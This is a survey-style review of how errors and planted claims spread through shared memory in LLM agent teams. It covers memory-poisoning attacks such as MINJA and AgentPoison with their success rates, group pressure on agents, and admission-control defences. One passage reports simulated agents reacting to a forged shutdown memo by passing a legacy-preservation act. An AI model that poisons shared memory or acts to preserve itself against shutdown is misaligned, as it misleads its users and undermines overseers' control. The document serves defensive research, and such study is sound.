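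Success rates alone can't show that errors passed from earlier rules to later ones, since a stored rule could also do harm by being irrelevant to the next task. Wang and colleagues traced which rules the agents had seen when they created the records behind later rules. They flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of the six settings, later rules that traced back to flagged rules were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. This fits the theory that errors are passed on, but difficult tasks could have produced both the earlier and the later flags, and the published totals don't include the number of rules in each group.

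The advice in a rule matters in the short term. On 30 multi-app tasks, Qwen succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. But checking rules before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, the success rate of a rule-based memory on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. Adding the screened rules to the system that normally discards rules lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

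In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) study an earlier point in the process, when an agent reviews its own work and draws the wrong lesson, which they call the Self-Confirmation Trap. In their example, an airline's rules forbid paying for a booking change with travel certificates. An agent tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. An accurate note about the failed payment would not count as a trap, because it wouldn't recommend repeating the mistake.

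Human annotators checked stored lessons from retail tasks in which at least one attempt had failed. When agents reviewed their own single attempts, 22% of the lessons were traps. The rate was 11% when one model compared four of its own attempts, and 5% with the researchers' method. In that method, two different models attempt the task, a third extracts lessons, and the first two must both approve each lesson. In a separate test, this approval step rejected 88% of incorrect lessons but also 18% of correct ones.

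To see whether wrong lessons affect later behaviour, Zhu and colleagues selected new tasks for which the retriever returned a confirmed trap. They ran the tasks 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version:

| Lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

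The error rate was still 30% after the lesson was removed, so the model often made the same mistake without it. Correcting the lesson worked better than removing it, probably because the correction also warned the agent about a mistake it tended to make. The researchers chose cases in which the wrong lesson had come up, so the figures don't show how often memory causes errors in general.

### Do groups amplify errors or correct them?

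In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group can talk an agent out of a correct answer. They compare this to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. Their benchmark has 4,838 multiple-choice questions. An agent first answers each question alone, then reads a conversation in which other agents support the same wrong answer, and answers again.

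In one version, the agent answers immediately. In another, an LLM first condenses the conversation into a short summary, and the agent later answers from that summary. These are the shares of originally correct answers that became wrong, for five of the 13 models:

| Model | Answering immediately | Answering from the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
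| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

The summary weakened the group's influence on 12 of the 13 models, but much of that influence usually remained. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which gave more wrong answers when answering from the summary than during the conversation. This partly agrees with Kwon's finding that agents act on confident statements in memory, although the summary also left out much of the group's arguing.

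In a further version, five agents had assigned roles, including an expert who endorsed the false answer and a doubter who eventually accepted it. Nine of the 13 models changed more answers with these roles than without them. When answering immediately, Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 35.2% of its correct answers, up from 15.5%. Warnings in the prompt and additional training reduced the effect by an average of 74%.

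By contrast, *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that the error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 across three successive agents, so the later agents removed more error than they added.

The two results are compatible because the designs differ. Xu and colleagues planted the error and had several agents defend it, so the tested agent faced a united group from the start. When one agent makes a mistake by itself, at first only that agent has stated it, and the next agent can challenge it without contradicting any others.

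It also matters whether corrections replace the error. In a chain of messages, an agent that corrects its predecessor's text passes on only the corrected version, but a store that keeps everything still contains the wrong version, which the next search can return. If agent F were the last in a chain, its "70 °C" would be the team's answer, whereas in the shared store its note is one of six that a search could return.

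A chain can also pass on an error if no agent in it has better information. The agents in Xu and colleagues' tests could rely only on what they had learned in training. Immediately after a conversation without assigned roles, eight of the 13 models gave up more than half of the answers they had originally got right. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the stores that started at 90% false contained one true entry, and the model had no way to tell which entry was true. Agents are more likely to correct one another when one of them can check the answer against something outside the conversation, such as a datasheet or a test result.

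Agreement between agents is a poor measure of how much the loop contributes to errors. When Li and colleagues stopped the agents in their test system from reading one another's notes, most of the agreement disappeared, but at most one false write disappeared with it. The agents had apparently taken nearly all of their false claims from the original sources and would have stored them anyway.

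## How easily can someone plant a claim in shared memory?

An attacker can sometimes plant a false claim in shared memory just by sending an agent ordinary requests. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. In the best-known test, such attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. A later study found a 62% success rate when the memory was empty, but only about 7% when it already held six legitimate entries.

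### Stored, retrieved and believed

A planted claim has to pass three stages to do harm. The software must store it, the retriever must return it for the questions the attacker cares about, and an agent must believe it enough to act on it. The overall chance is

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved once stored) × P(acted on once retrieved)

Suppose a dishonest seller wants a team to think that the machine part tolerates 90 °C. If the chances of success at the three stages are 90%, 50% and 60%, the seller succeeds 27% of the time. Halving any one of these chances halves the seller's overall chance, so a defence can target whichever stage is easiest to protect.

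The form of a claim affects the third stage. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested a malicious agent that tried to lead its teammates to a wrong answer. When the agent only stated a false correction during the task, the attack succeeded in 4% to 18% of cases, depending on the benchmark. When the correction was in the team's memory and the malicious agent didn't draw attention to it, the attack succeeded in 23% to 60% of cases. The other agents leaned towards the wrong answer before reading anything from the malicious one.

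Agents resisted the malicious guidance better when they could work out the answer themselves. It influenced them in 38% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and in over 80% on two other benchmarks. Agents have to look up a part's temperature rating, so they would probably be less able to resist a false one.

### From write access to ordinary requests

Early attacks assumed that the attacker could edit the store. PoisonedRAG (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) corrupted the answers of RAG systems by adding malicious documents to the collections they searched. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted malicious examples in an agent's memory, and the agent would retrieve them when a request contained a particular trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The attacker didn't have to retrain the model,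 but *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out that AgentPoison requires direct access to the memory.

In MINJA (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is a regular user who needs only to send requests through the normal interface, and the agent itself writes the false records. Another user's request can later retrieve them if both users share the memory. The injection rate, which measures how often the false record gets into memory, was above 95%. The attack success rate, which measures how often the agent then gives the answer the attacker wanted, was above 70% on most datasets.

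Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that these rates depend on favourable conditions. MINJA's tests mostly used a store with few entries, a small number of attack requests and a fixed number of retrieved entries.

### Health records with and without earlier entries

Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about patients' health records. All the hospital's staff share its memory. The attacker's aim was to make a question about one patient return another patient's data, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the attack on a single pair of patients. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

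| Store before the attack | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six legitimate entries concerned the patient being asked about. The retriever ranked entries by how few single-character edits would turn them into the question, so these two tended to outrank the planted ones. Sending four attack requests instead of two made little difference when the agent retrieved three entries. The attacks in the last two rows also used four requests.

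Retrieving more entries gave the planted ones more chances to reach the model. In the last row, the six legitimate entries and four attack requests total ten, so the search could return the whole store. The attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded less often than with an empty store, so the legitimate entries seem to have influenced the model's answer as well as taking up places in the search results.

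Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, with its millions of records. But most of those records would be about other patients and might rank too low to be retrieved alongside the planted one. A new patient or a rarely used machine part may have no correct entry at all, which leaves the store effectively empty for that question. The study also tested only two small models from 2024, and some of its percentages don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50, so it is unclear how many runs each figure is based on.

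The researchers also tested a defence that gives each proposed entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on an LLM's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed entries, including legitimate ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of which were planted. All 82 had a perfect score, so filtering by the same score at retrieval would not have removed any planted entries.

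### One write, many readers

*Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a shared store, or a summariser that serves a whole fleet, can expose many agents to one planted claim. Suppose each agent that retrieves the seller's claim has a 20% chance of acting on it. If six agents retrieve it and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Agents running on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be between 20% and 74%. More readers also mean more chances that one of them notices the error and reports it.

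The agent that acts on a claim may never have seen where it came from. Agent A read the seller's page and could have noticed that the site looked suspicious, but Agent G sees only another agent's note. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) describes how a planted entry can look like a harmless preference or task note until the system promotes it to shared memory or another agent reuses it. The harm can then occur long after the attack, in an unrelated task.

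TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) gives an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page falsely claiming that a fake company handles emergency travel bookings, and stores the claim. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. By then, nothing would prompt the user or the assistant to revisit the web page.

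### False information in eight simulated towns

The startup Emergence AI studied delayed effects in Emergence World 2, an experiment it published in September 2026. The business news site Inc. Russia describes eight simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth mixed several. Most ran for 16 days, but the mixed town ran for 21 and the Grok 4.3 town died out on day four. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) also reports eight towns, but *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven.

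From day four to day seven, the researchers sent the agents messages that linked to a malicious page or contained malicious instructions. In all seven towns that faced this attack, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Some kept interacting with the malicious content, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the malicious address again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science, a science news site, observes that someone checking immediately after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

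Recognising a threat therefore did not reliably keep it out of memory. Agents may have stored the address without the warning, much as summaries can drop the doubts attached to a claim.

On day ten, every agent received a forged memo from the town's administrator. It claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. According to Inc. Russia, the agents in every town started to act before anyone had checked the memo. The later responses differed:

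- In the Gemini town, agents passed an act to preserve their legacy within 78 minutes. Over the next five days they approved several constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank.
- In the DeepSeek town, several agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating.
- In the Claude town, agents did not publicly correct the claim for two days, and by then they had built other ideas around it.

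The DeepSeek town shows that even a quick correction may not displace a false claim. The differences between models are weaker evidence, because each model had only one town to itself and chance could have played a large part. The researchers also designed the towns to expose weaknesses. The memo went to every agent at once, so the experiment can't show how far a claim would have spread from a single entry in a shared store.

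### A defence that trusts no single agent

An LLM that checks entries can make the same mistakes as the agents that wrote them. *EQUIMEM* (Meng, Narvekar and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a defence that doesn't use any model to judge whether an entry is true. It protects the memory that several agents share while debating a task over a number of rounds. When an agent proposes an entry, the software calculates two scores by comparing the entry with the rest of the memory.

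In a store that uses embeddings, the first score is

detection score = 1 − (close neighbours of the new entry / average number of close neighbours)

An entry with many close neighbours could come up in a wide range of searches, so it gets a low score. If the average is ten neighbours, an entry with two neighbours gets 0.8 and an entry with ten gets 0.

For the second score, the software picks one pending search at random from each of the other agents and runs each search with and without the new entry. The more the entry changes the results, the lower its score. The software then multiplies the two scores, takes the square root, and admits the entry if the result is at least the median for recently admitted entries.

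The software also shortens the vectors of low-scoring entries to give them less weight in later searches. This has no effect if the retriever ranks by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length.

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem on four benchmarks with four kinds of memory and three debate systems, and it beat the other defences in every combination. In one set-up with questions that require several facts, accuracy was 27.5% without memory, 32.3% with an unprotected memory and 56.4% with EquiMem. None of the agents in these tests was malicious, so the gain came from handling ordinary errors better.

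In a further test of EquiMem, one, two or three of the six agents were adversarial. The adversaries either planted false entries or faked searches to help bad entries get in. EquiMem's performance fell by 2% to 5% with one adversary and by 9% to 16% with three. With three adversaries, performance fell by 19% to 35% under two simpler defences, an LLM that scored each entry and a filter for text to which a language model assigned a low probability. Agents using these simpler defences often did worse than agents with no memory.

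EquiMem measures how well an entry fits with what is already in memory, not whether it is true, so it assumes the existing memory is mostly sound. In the machine part store, the datasheet note could change what other agents retrieve, and EquiMem would then penalise it as it would a planted entry. Its scores are also little help in judging claims on subjects the store doesn't yet cover.

The defence also assumes that dishonest agents will tend to submit visibly bad searches, because it checks the form of a search. An agent loses influence if its searches are empty, malformed or unrelated to its declared context. If 30% of them fail this check, its weight settles at 0.7. Meng and colleagues credit the results with three adversaries to the "honest majority", but only half of the six agents are honest. When an honest agent proposes an entry, the software samples searches from five agents, three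 of them adversarial.

The tests also measured how well agents did their tasks, not how many false entries got into memory, so a planted claim that no task involved would not have lowered the score.

### When the attacker can choose the wording and the source

An entry that gives the rating as 90 °C looks the same whether an agent misread a page or a seller planted the figure. But an attacker can adapt to a defence and try again, so some checks that catch honest mistakes stop working:

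| Defence | Against an honest mistake | Against a planted claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the claim with a reliable source that agents can't edit | Works if the source covers the claim | Works equally well |
| Make sure agents also see other entries on the question | Can reveal a conflict | Helps, unless planted entries crowd out the others |
| Keep hedges and attributions | Preserves the writer's doubts | Fails if the attacker sounds certain |
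| Have an LLM rate each entry, or filter out unusual text | Catches some errors | Weak against fluent, plausible text |
| Trust the source that an entry names | Helps if agents name sources accurately | Fails if the attacker names a reputable one |
| Count independent sources | Discounts copies | Fails if the attacker can pose as several sources |

Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any redirection of patient records against a database that nobody can alter, like the directory that prevented errors in Kwon's tests. Such a source protects against both kinds of error, but many claims in a shared store can't be checked against one.

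Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its origin, source type, risk score and whether a user has confirmed it. If a new memory contradicts an existing one, the system would hold it until the user decides. TechRadar cautions that scoring makes poisoning harder but doesn't change how an agent treats a false memory that gets through.

A record of origin is more useful if the software creates it, because an attacker can't type in a more credible source. The record also has to trace the claim back past the agent that wrote the entry. In a MINJA attack, the agent writes the false entry itself, so a field that names only the writer would identify the agent but not the user who misled it.

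## Which checks keep false claims out of shared memory?

An admission policy determines whether an agent's proposed claim enters shared memory. In recent tests, every policy admitted many false claims, rejected many true ones, or left much of the work to people. The best automatic rule admitted only claims from official sources, but it failed when a copied false claim carried an official label.

### Seven policies and six notes

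Suppose agents A to F propose their notes about the machine part to an empty store. Seven kinds of policy would treat the notes as follows:

| Policy | Rule | The five 90 °C notes | The 70 °C note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit all | Every proposal enters | Enter | Enters |
| Vote | A claim enters if more agents support it than oppose it | Enter | Stays out, by five votes to one |
| Independent sources | A claim needs two sources that did not copy each other | Stay out, if the software recognises the copies | Stays out, because only the datasheet supports it |
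| Consistency check | The cited source must support the claim | A's note enters, because the web page does give 90 °C | Enters |
| Model judge | An LLM reads the claim and its sources and decides | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Source-type gate | Only approved types of source count | Stay out, unless a label presents the page as official | Enters |
| Human review | A person decides | Stay out, if the reviewer finds the datasheet | Enters after a delay |

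A consistency check can also compare a proposal with the entries already in the store. A's note would contradict none of them, while the datasheet note would contradict five. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this kind of check made mostly false stores worse.

### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues compared such policies on their Correlated Promotion Benchmark, a test system with six agents and six rounds. In each round, the agents read any sources assigned to them and the entries in the store, then propose claims. The policy receives each claim, the text and type of its cited sources, the existing entries and any origin the agent declared. It can admit the claim, request more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. Only admission changes the store. In the sixth round, a separate agent answers a question using only the store.

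In one scenario, two agents read web texts that disagree about who a county board has appointed as its head. Two rounds later, another agent reads a register document that confirms one of the names. Other scenarios supply a single source, a copy of that source, or independent support.

Four models each played all the roles in 100 runs: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. These are the lowest and highest results across the four:

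| Policy | Runs with a false final answer | Runs with a true final answer, where a true value existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit all | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Vote | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model judge | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Two independent sources | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 47% for the policies, excluding the gate, that usually produced an answer, but the Claude judge's figure is 19%.

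The source-type gate admits a recent claim from an authoritative source, such as an official register, unless something contradicts it. Its low error rate depends on the mix of scenarios, because all 35 false claims it admitted came from the 40 runs in which a reworded copy of a falsehood carried an authoritative label. It also admitted nothing in scenarios where agents had to combine a background fact with a later report, so it produced no true answers there.

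The independent-sources rule avoided false answers mainly by admitting very little. With every model, it rejected a larger share of the true proposals than of the false ones. Dong and colleagues' copy-detection method made the same decisions as this rule with three of the four models, because the benchmark's versions of both recognised copies by their similar wording.

The vote in the benchmark counts cited sources instead of agents. One supporting source is enough to admit a claim if nothing visible contradicts it, so the vote would admit A's note immediately. With Llama, it rejected 89% of false proposals, mostly restatements that cited no source. But the number of reads made while a false entry was available fell by only 2%, because one copy of a false claim exposes the same agents to it as ten copies do. A policy can therefore reject most false proposals and still do little to protect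 the agents that read the store.

Among the model judges, Qwen admitted every proposal and Gemma nearly every one, while Llama and Claude roughly halved the exposure to false entries. With Llama as the judge, 78% of the relevant runs produced true answers and 22% produced false ones, which may suit a team that can tolerate some errors.

A strict judge can still make many wrong decisions. Li and colleagues also tested policies on 400 fixed cases built from public fact-checking and reference data, where a formula defined the right decision. Claude admitted 8% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 23% to 29% for the other three models. But it kept 54% of all claims private and made the right decision in only 41% of cases. Two classifiers trained on 600 similar cases were right about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed rule. Combining several signals may therefore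 work better than relying on one, although the classifiers only had to match the formula and were not tested in a running team of agents.

### Copied, reworded and independent falsehoods

To find out what the policies respond to, Li and colleagues gave one agent two sources for the same claim. They varied whether the claim was true and how the second source related to the first. These are the shares of runs in which each policy admitted the claim:

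| Second source | Claim | Admit all | Model judge | Two independent sources | Source-type gate | Perfect record of copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | False | 90% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy | True | 95% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | False | 95% | 57% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | True | 100% | 55% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent official document | False | 100% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
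| Independent official document | True | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 to 40 runs, and not every row includes every model, so small differences mean little. Overall, admission depended much more on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true.

The independent-sources rule identified copies by their wording, so it caught exact copies but missed most reworded ones, which are more common in shared memory. A version that treated two texts as copies if each implied the other rejected 90% of the reworded false claims, but also 85% of the reworded true ones.

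The source-type gate rejected every copy labelled as web text, but it did so because of the label, not because it detected copying. When the reworded copy of a falsehood carried an authoritative label, the gate admitted it in 35 of 40 runs, and the final answer was false in 70% of runs.

The last column shows the independent-sources rule when it is given the actual copying relations, which no real policy would know. This version rejected all the copies, but in 95% of runs it still admitted false claims that had independent support. Better lineage records would solve the rewording problem, but other evidence is needed to tell which independent sources are right.

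### What happens after a false claim enters

Across 553 questions for which the store held one false entry and no true one, the final agent gave the false answer in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A high rate was likely, because the agent was told that the team shared "vetted beliefs" and that it should use nothing else. The result shows that an agent with no other source provides almost no further protection against false entries, but it doesn't show how often an agent with a search tool would repeat them.

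The agent was much less likely to give only the false answer when memory also held a true entry. In 160 such cases, it gave only the false answer 15% of the time and both answers another 29% of the time. Counting both kinds of response, the false value appeared in 60% of Qwen's answers, 43% of Gemma's, 33% of Llama's and 16% of Claude's. When three or more false entries sat beside a true one, the agent gave only the false answer 42% of the time, but this figure is based on just 24 cases.

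In all of these scenarios, an official document later confirmed the true value. Wording such as "Local records confirm" may have helped the agent choose. Even so, the result suggests a policy can do harm by rejecting a true claim. If a policy rejected the datasheet note, for example, the machine part store would have no entry that might stop an agent from answering 90 °C.

The system allowed policies to contest, downgrade or replace entries, but none of the tested policies did, so all 1,695 false entries admitted across the tests stayed in place. When Li and colleagues swapped the order in which two conflicting sources arrived and admitted everything, the number of false or true entries changed in every pair of Llama runs, six of ten Gemma pairs and none of the Qwen pairs.

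Li and colleagues also measured how much of the problem came from agents writing back what they had read. They repeated 60 runs with Claude and 60 with Qwen under the admit-all policy, but stopped the six agents from reading the store. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, and proposals that cited a shared entry as their basis fell from 189 to zero. False entries fell only from 28 to 27, and false answers from 27% to 23%. With Qwen, false entries stayed at 33.

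This is only weak evidence that write-back is harmless, because six rounds leave little time for errors to accumulate and the admit-all policy never counts support for a claim. With a voting policy, the repeated claims might help a falsehood get into shared memory, but nobody has tested this.

### Checking that a claim is consistent

In the benchmark, two published systems did little to keep out false claims. One was Mem0, which merges new facts with similar stored ones. When the policy admitted everything, Mem0 merged 67% of Gemma's proposals and 86% of Llama's into existing entries. False answers still occurred in 32% to 51% of runs, about the same as with an ordinary store. Merging the five 90 °C notes, for example, would still leave the false figure available for retrieval.

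*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the other system, which looks for memories that lead to unusual reasoning. An LLM explains how each retrieved memory bears on the request. The software reduces each explanation to a chain of linked facts and discards memories whose chains differ too much from the others. It stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent consults before later actions.

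In Wei and colleagues' own tests on an agent that answers questions about health records, the system cut the share of attacks in which a poisoned record got through retrieval from 100% to about 2% or less. But the attack still produced the wrong final result in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and retriever. Accuracy on legitimate health questions fell in three of the four set-ups, in one of them from 83% to 71%. In their test of a team of agents exposed to misinformation, the system raised task success from 80% to 95%.

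Retrieving more memories strengthened the defence. In one health-record set-up, retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the attack's final success rate from 42% to 4%. Wei and colleagues assume that most stored memories are sound, so a larger sample gives a more reliable consensus. In the machine part store, the software could discard the datasheet note and record the reasoning behind "70 °C" as a mistake to avoid.

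In Li and colleagues' benchmark, A-MemGuard's consistency check rejected 18% of the false proposals from Llama, 1% from Gemma and none from Qwen or Claude. The false proposals came with sources that supported them, so the check found nothing inconsistent. It also withheld about a third of Claude's true proposals. Li and colleagues applied the check when agents wrote to memory, but Wei and colleagues designed it for retrieval, so the benchmark didn't test the complete A-MemGuard system.

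A check against the source is better suited to errors that an agent introduces itself. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, ask an LLM several times how strongly a text supports a proposed fact, on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

The software adds the fact to shared memory if its average rating reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. If agent F misread the datasheet and proposed "rated to 90 °C", five ratings near zero would keep the error out. But if the web page itself gave the wrong figure, the ratings would be high and A's note would pass.

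Zhang and Li tested the gate on pairs of true and false facts that differed in one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. These are the results with Qwen2.5-32B:

| Test material | False share without the gate | False share with the gate | True facts admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short synthetic texts | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Conversations about personal details | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |
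| Long conversations | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |

When converted into counts, the second and third rows imply that the gate admitted 22 of 41 false facts about personal details and 15 of 50 from the long conversations, even though the store already contained the true versions. The gate also rejected 42% of the true facts from the long conversations, because those conversations often gave the evidence indirectly or spread it over many turns. With three other models, the false share in the two conversation sets ranged from 19% to 40%.

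The gate is fast enough to run on every write. Five ratings took about a quarter to a third of a second per fact, and a version with a single model call took less than 0.03 seconds. The faster version worked well on short, structured texts but did worse on long conversations. Zhang and Li recommend the gate mainly for facts taken from documents or tools, and warn that it can't replace a check against an authoritative source.

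Some checks do more harm than good. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested a gate meant to keep poisoned entries out of a memory used in debates between agents. The gate rejected none of 122 poisoned entries at first, and only three after several repairs. All the false values were names already in the memory, but only 53% of the true values were, so the false claims looked more familiar.

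The same gate also marked older entries as invalid. It did this 123 times, sometimes to true claims, and answer quality fell by 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. Successful attacks rose from seven to nine, a difference too small to mean much.

A digital signature doesn't keep false entries out of shared memory, because it proves only who wrote them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a hijacked but authorised component can sign false entries. The component can also add similar false entries until they look normal, which defeats checks that search for unusual ones.

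### Sending doubtful claims to people

Another approach is to automate only the easy decisions. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) proposes GovMem, which can store a claim, reject it or send it to a human reviewer. GovMem first gathers similar observations from agents' records and groups those that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that they don't count as separate evidence. It then looks for counterevidence and checks where the claim applies before deciding.

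In a simulation, GovMem reduced the unsafe share of stored claims from 60% to 4%, while storing 96% of the good claims and sending 15% of all claims to review. Qi and colleagues designed the simulation around the signals that GovMem uses, so real records were a harder test. They took 120 proposed memories from their own project's records and reports, and people judged 67 of them safe to store automatically. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

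| Policy | Claims not judged safe but stored, out of 53 | Safe claims not stored automatically, out of 67 | Claims sent to review, out of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store everything | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Check sources and scope | 39 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 7 | 2 | 45 |
| Review all claims without independent support | 2 | 8 | 59 |
| GovMem | 1 | 37 | 83 |

Qi and colleagues report that with the check of sources and scope, 37.1% of stored claims were not safe, compared with 3.2% with GovMem. They call this share the false promotion rate. Li and colleagues measure the share of false proposals that a policy admits, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

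GovMem kept unsafe claims out mostly by storing very little. It sent 69% of the claims to review and stored only 30 of the 67 safe ones (a direct recall of 0.448). The other 37 went to a reviewer, so none was lost. A simpler policy of reviewing every claim without independent support stored 59 of the safe claims and needed 24 fewer reviews, while storing only one more unsafe claim.

That simpler policy requires information about which observations depend on one another. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a version that had to recognise copies by their wording admitted 78% of the false claims that had a reworded copy. The policy's good result in the project's own records may therefore not hold for a store with poor records of origin.

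The results were also weaker on the 35 memories that Qi and colleagues had set aside for a final test. In that test, 11.1% of the claims GovMem stored were unsafe, probably one out of nine. The uncertainty range is zero to 37.5%, so the test is too small to give a reliable error rate.

Qi and colleagues then examined records from two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. They selected 133 proposed memories that seemed especially important to check, including 72 that GovMem had selected for storage and 11 that had passed an additional verification step. Human reviewers rejected 114, marked the other 19 as needing further review, and judged none safe for automatic storage.

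Many of the 133 contained routine test output, file listings or an agent's account of its own debugging, which the software had wrongly classified as reusable knowledge. All 11 that had passed the verification step were rejected. Passing a test suite, or appearing to, can therefore be weak evidence for a general claim. The sample was deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show that coding agents never produce useful memories.

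Human reviewers also make errors. Two reviewers independently chose the same label for only 78 of the 133 memories, or 59%. Cohen's kappa was 0.208, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers mostly disagreed about whether to reject a memory or review it further, and no memory received a "safe" label from both. The finding that none was safe is therefore firmer than the split between 114 and 19. A team that relies on reviewers would still need a way to settle many disagreements.

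Qi and colleagues measured what enters memory and how much review it takes, but not how much harm the review prevents. They have prepared an experiment on whether wrongly stored memories affect later decisions, but have not run it.

### Why no policy wins on every measure

Li and colleagues' benchmark measures false claims admitted and true claims lost, but not human work. The last column of this table is therefore an inference from how each policy operates:

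| Policy | False proposals admitted | True proposals not admitted | Work left to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admit all | 100% | 0% | Finding and correcting errors later |
| Vote | 11–100% | 4–90% | Settling contradictions |
| Model judge | 33–100% | 0–68% | Checking the judge |
| Two independent sources | 12–31% | 87–95% | Finding second sources |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 52–87% | Keeping source labels accurate |

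The third column overstates the loss in some cases. An agent may propose a true claim already in the store, and rejecting the repeat does little harm. With Llama, the source-type gate rejected 87% of the true proposals, but the final answer was still true in 65% of the runs that had a true value.

The first two measures conflict because the evidence available to a policy is often the same for a false claim as for a true one. A's note and F's note each rest on one document, so a rule that requires one source admits both, and a rule that requires two rejects both. The source-type gate can separate them, but only because manufacturers' datasheets tend to be more accurate than resellers' pages, and only while the source labels are correct.

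More information could distinguish the two notes, but someone has to supply it, for example by testing the part in a laboratory or contacting the manufacturer. A reliable directory restored correct decisions in Kwon's experiments, but someone would have to maintain such a directory. Systems that analyse the notes already in the store, such as CAMA, can discount copies without this work, but they can't obtain evidence that isn't there.

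The best policy therefore depends on how many extra reviews a team would accept to avoid storing one unsafe claim. In Qi and colleagues' 120 cases, GovMem stored one fewer unsafe claim than the simpler review policy but needed 24 more reviews. Ignoring the delay to safe claims, GovMem is the better choice only if avoiding one unsafe claim is worth at least 24 reviews. The GPT-5.5 judge stored five more unsafe claims than the simpler policy but needed 14 fewer reviews, so it is the better choice if avoiding an unsafe claim is worth less than about three reviews. These thresholds are based on a handful of errors and would change with another set of claims, but a team could run the same calculation on its own records.

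An admission policy also applies before anyone knows how a claim will perform in use. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that stores a verifier's rating and confidence with each memory, along with links to conflicting entries, and later uses these records to rank, merge or retire the memory. The system beat the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with gains of 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena's web tasks. A version that used the verifier without these lasting records helped less. The tests measured completed tasks rather than false claims, so they support continued checking after admission but don't show how many false claims it removes.

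## How can a running system tell frequent retrieval from good support?

A running system can tell them apart only if it records where each entry came from as well as how often agents read it.

### What to log

Five kinds of record would cover the machine part example:

- **Each write:** the text, the agent that wrote it and the time.
- **Each retrieval:** the agent, its question, and the entries returned, in order.
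- **The entries in view at each write:** everything from the store that the agent had in its context when it wrote a new entry.
- **The original source:** the document or tool output behind the entry, with a saved copy in case it changes.
- **The last check:** when someone last compared the claim with its source, and the result.

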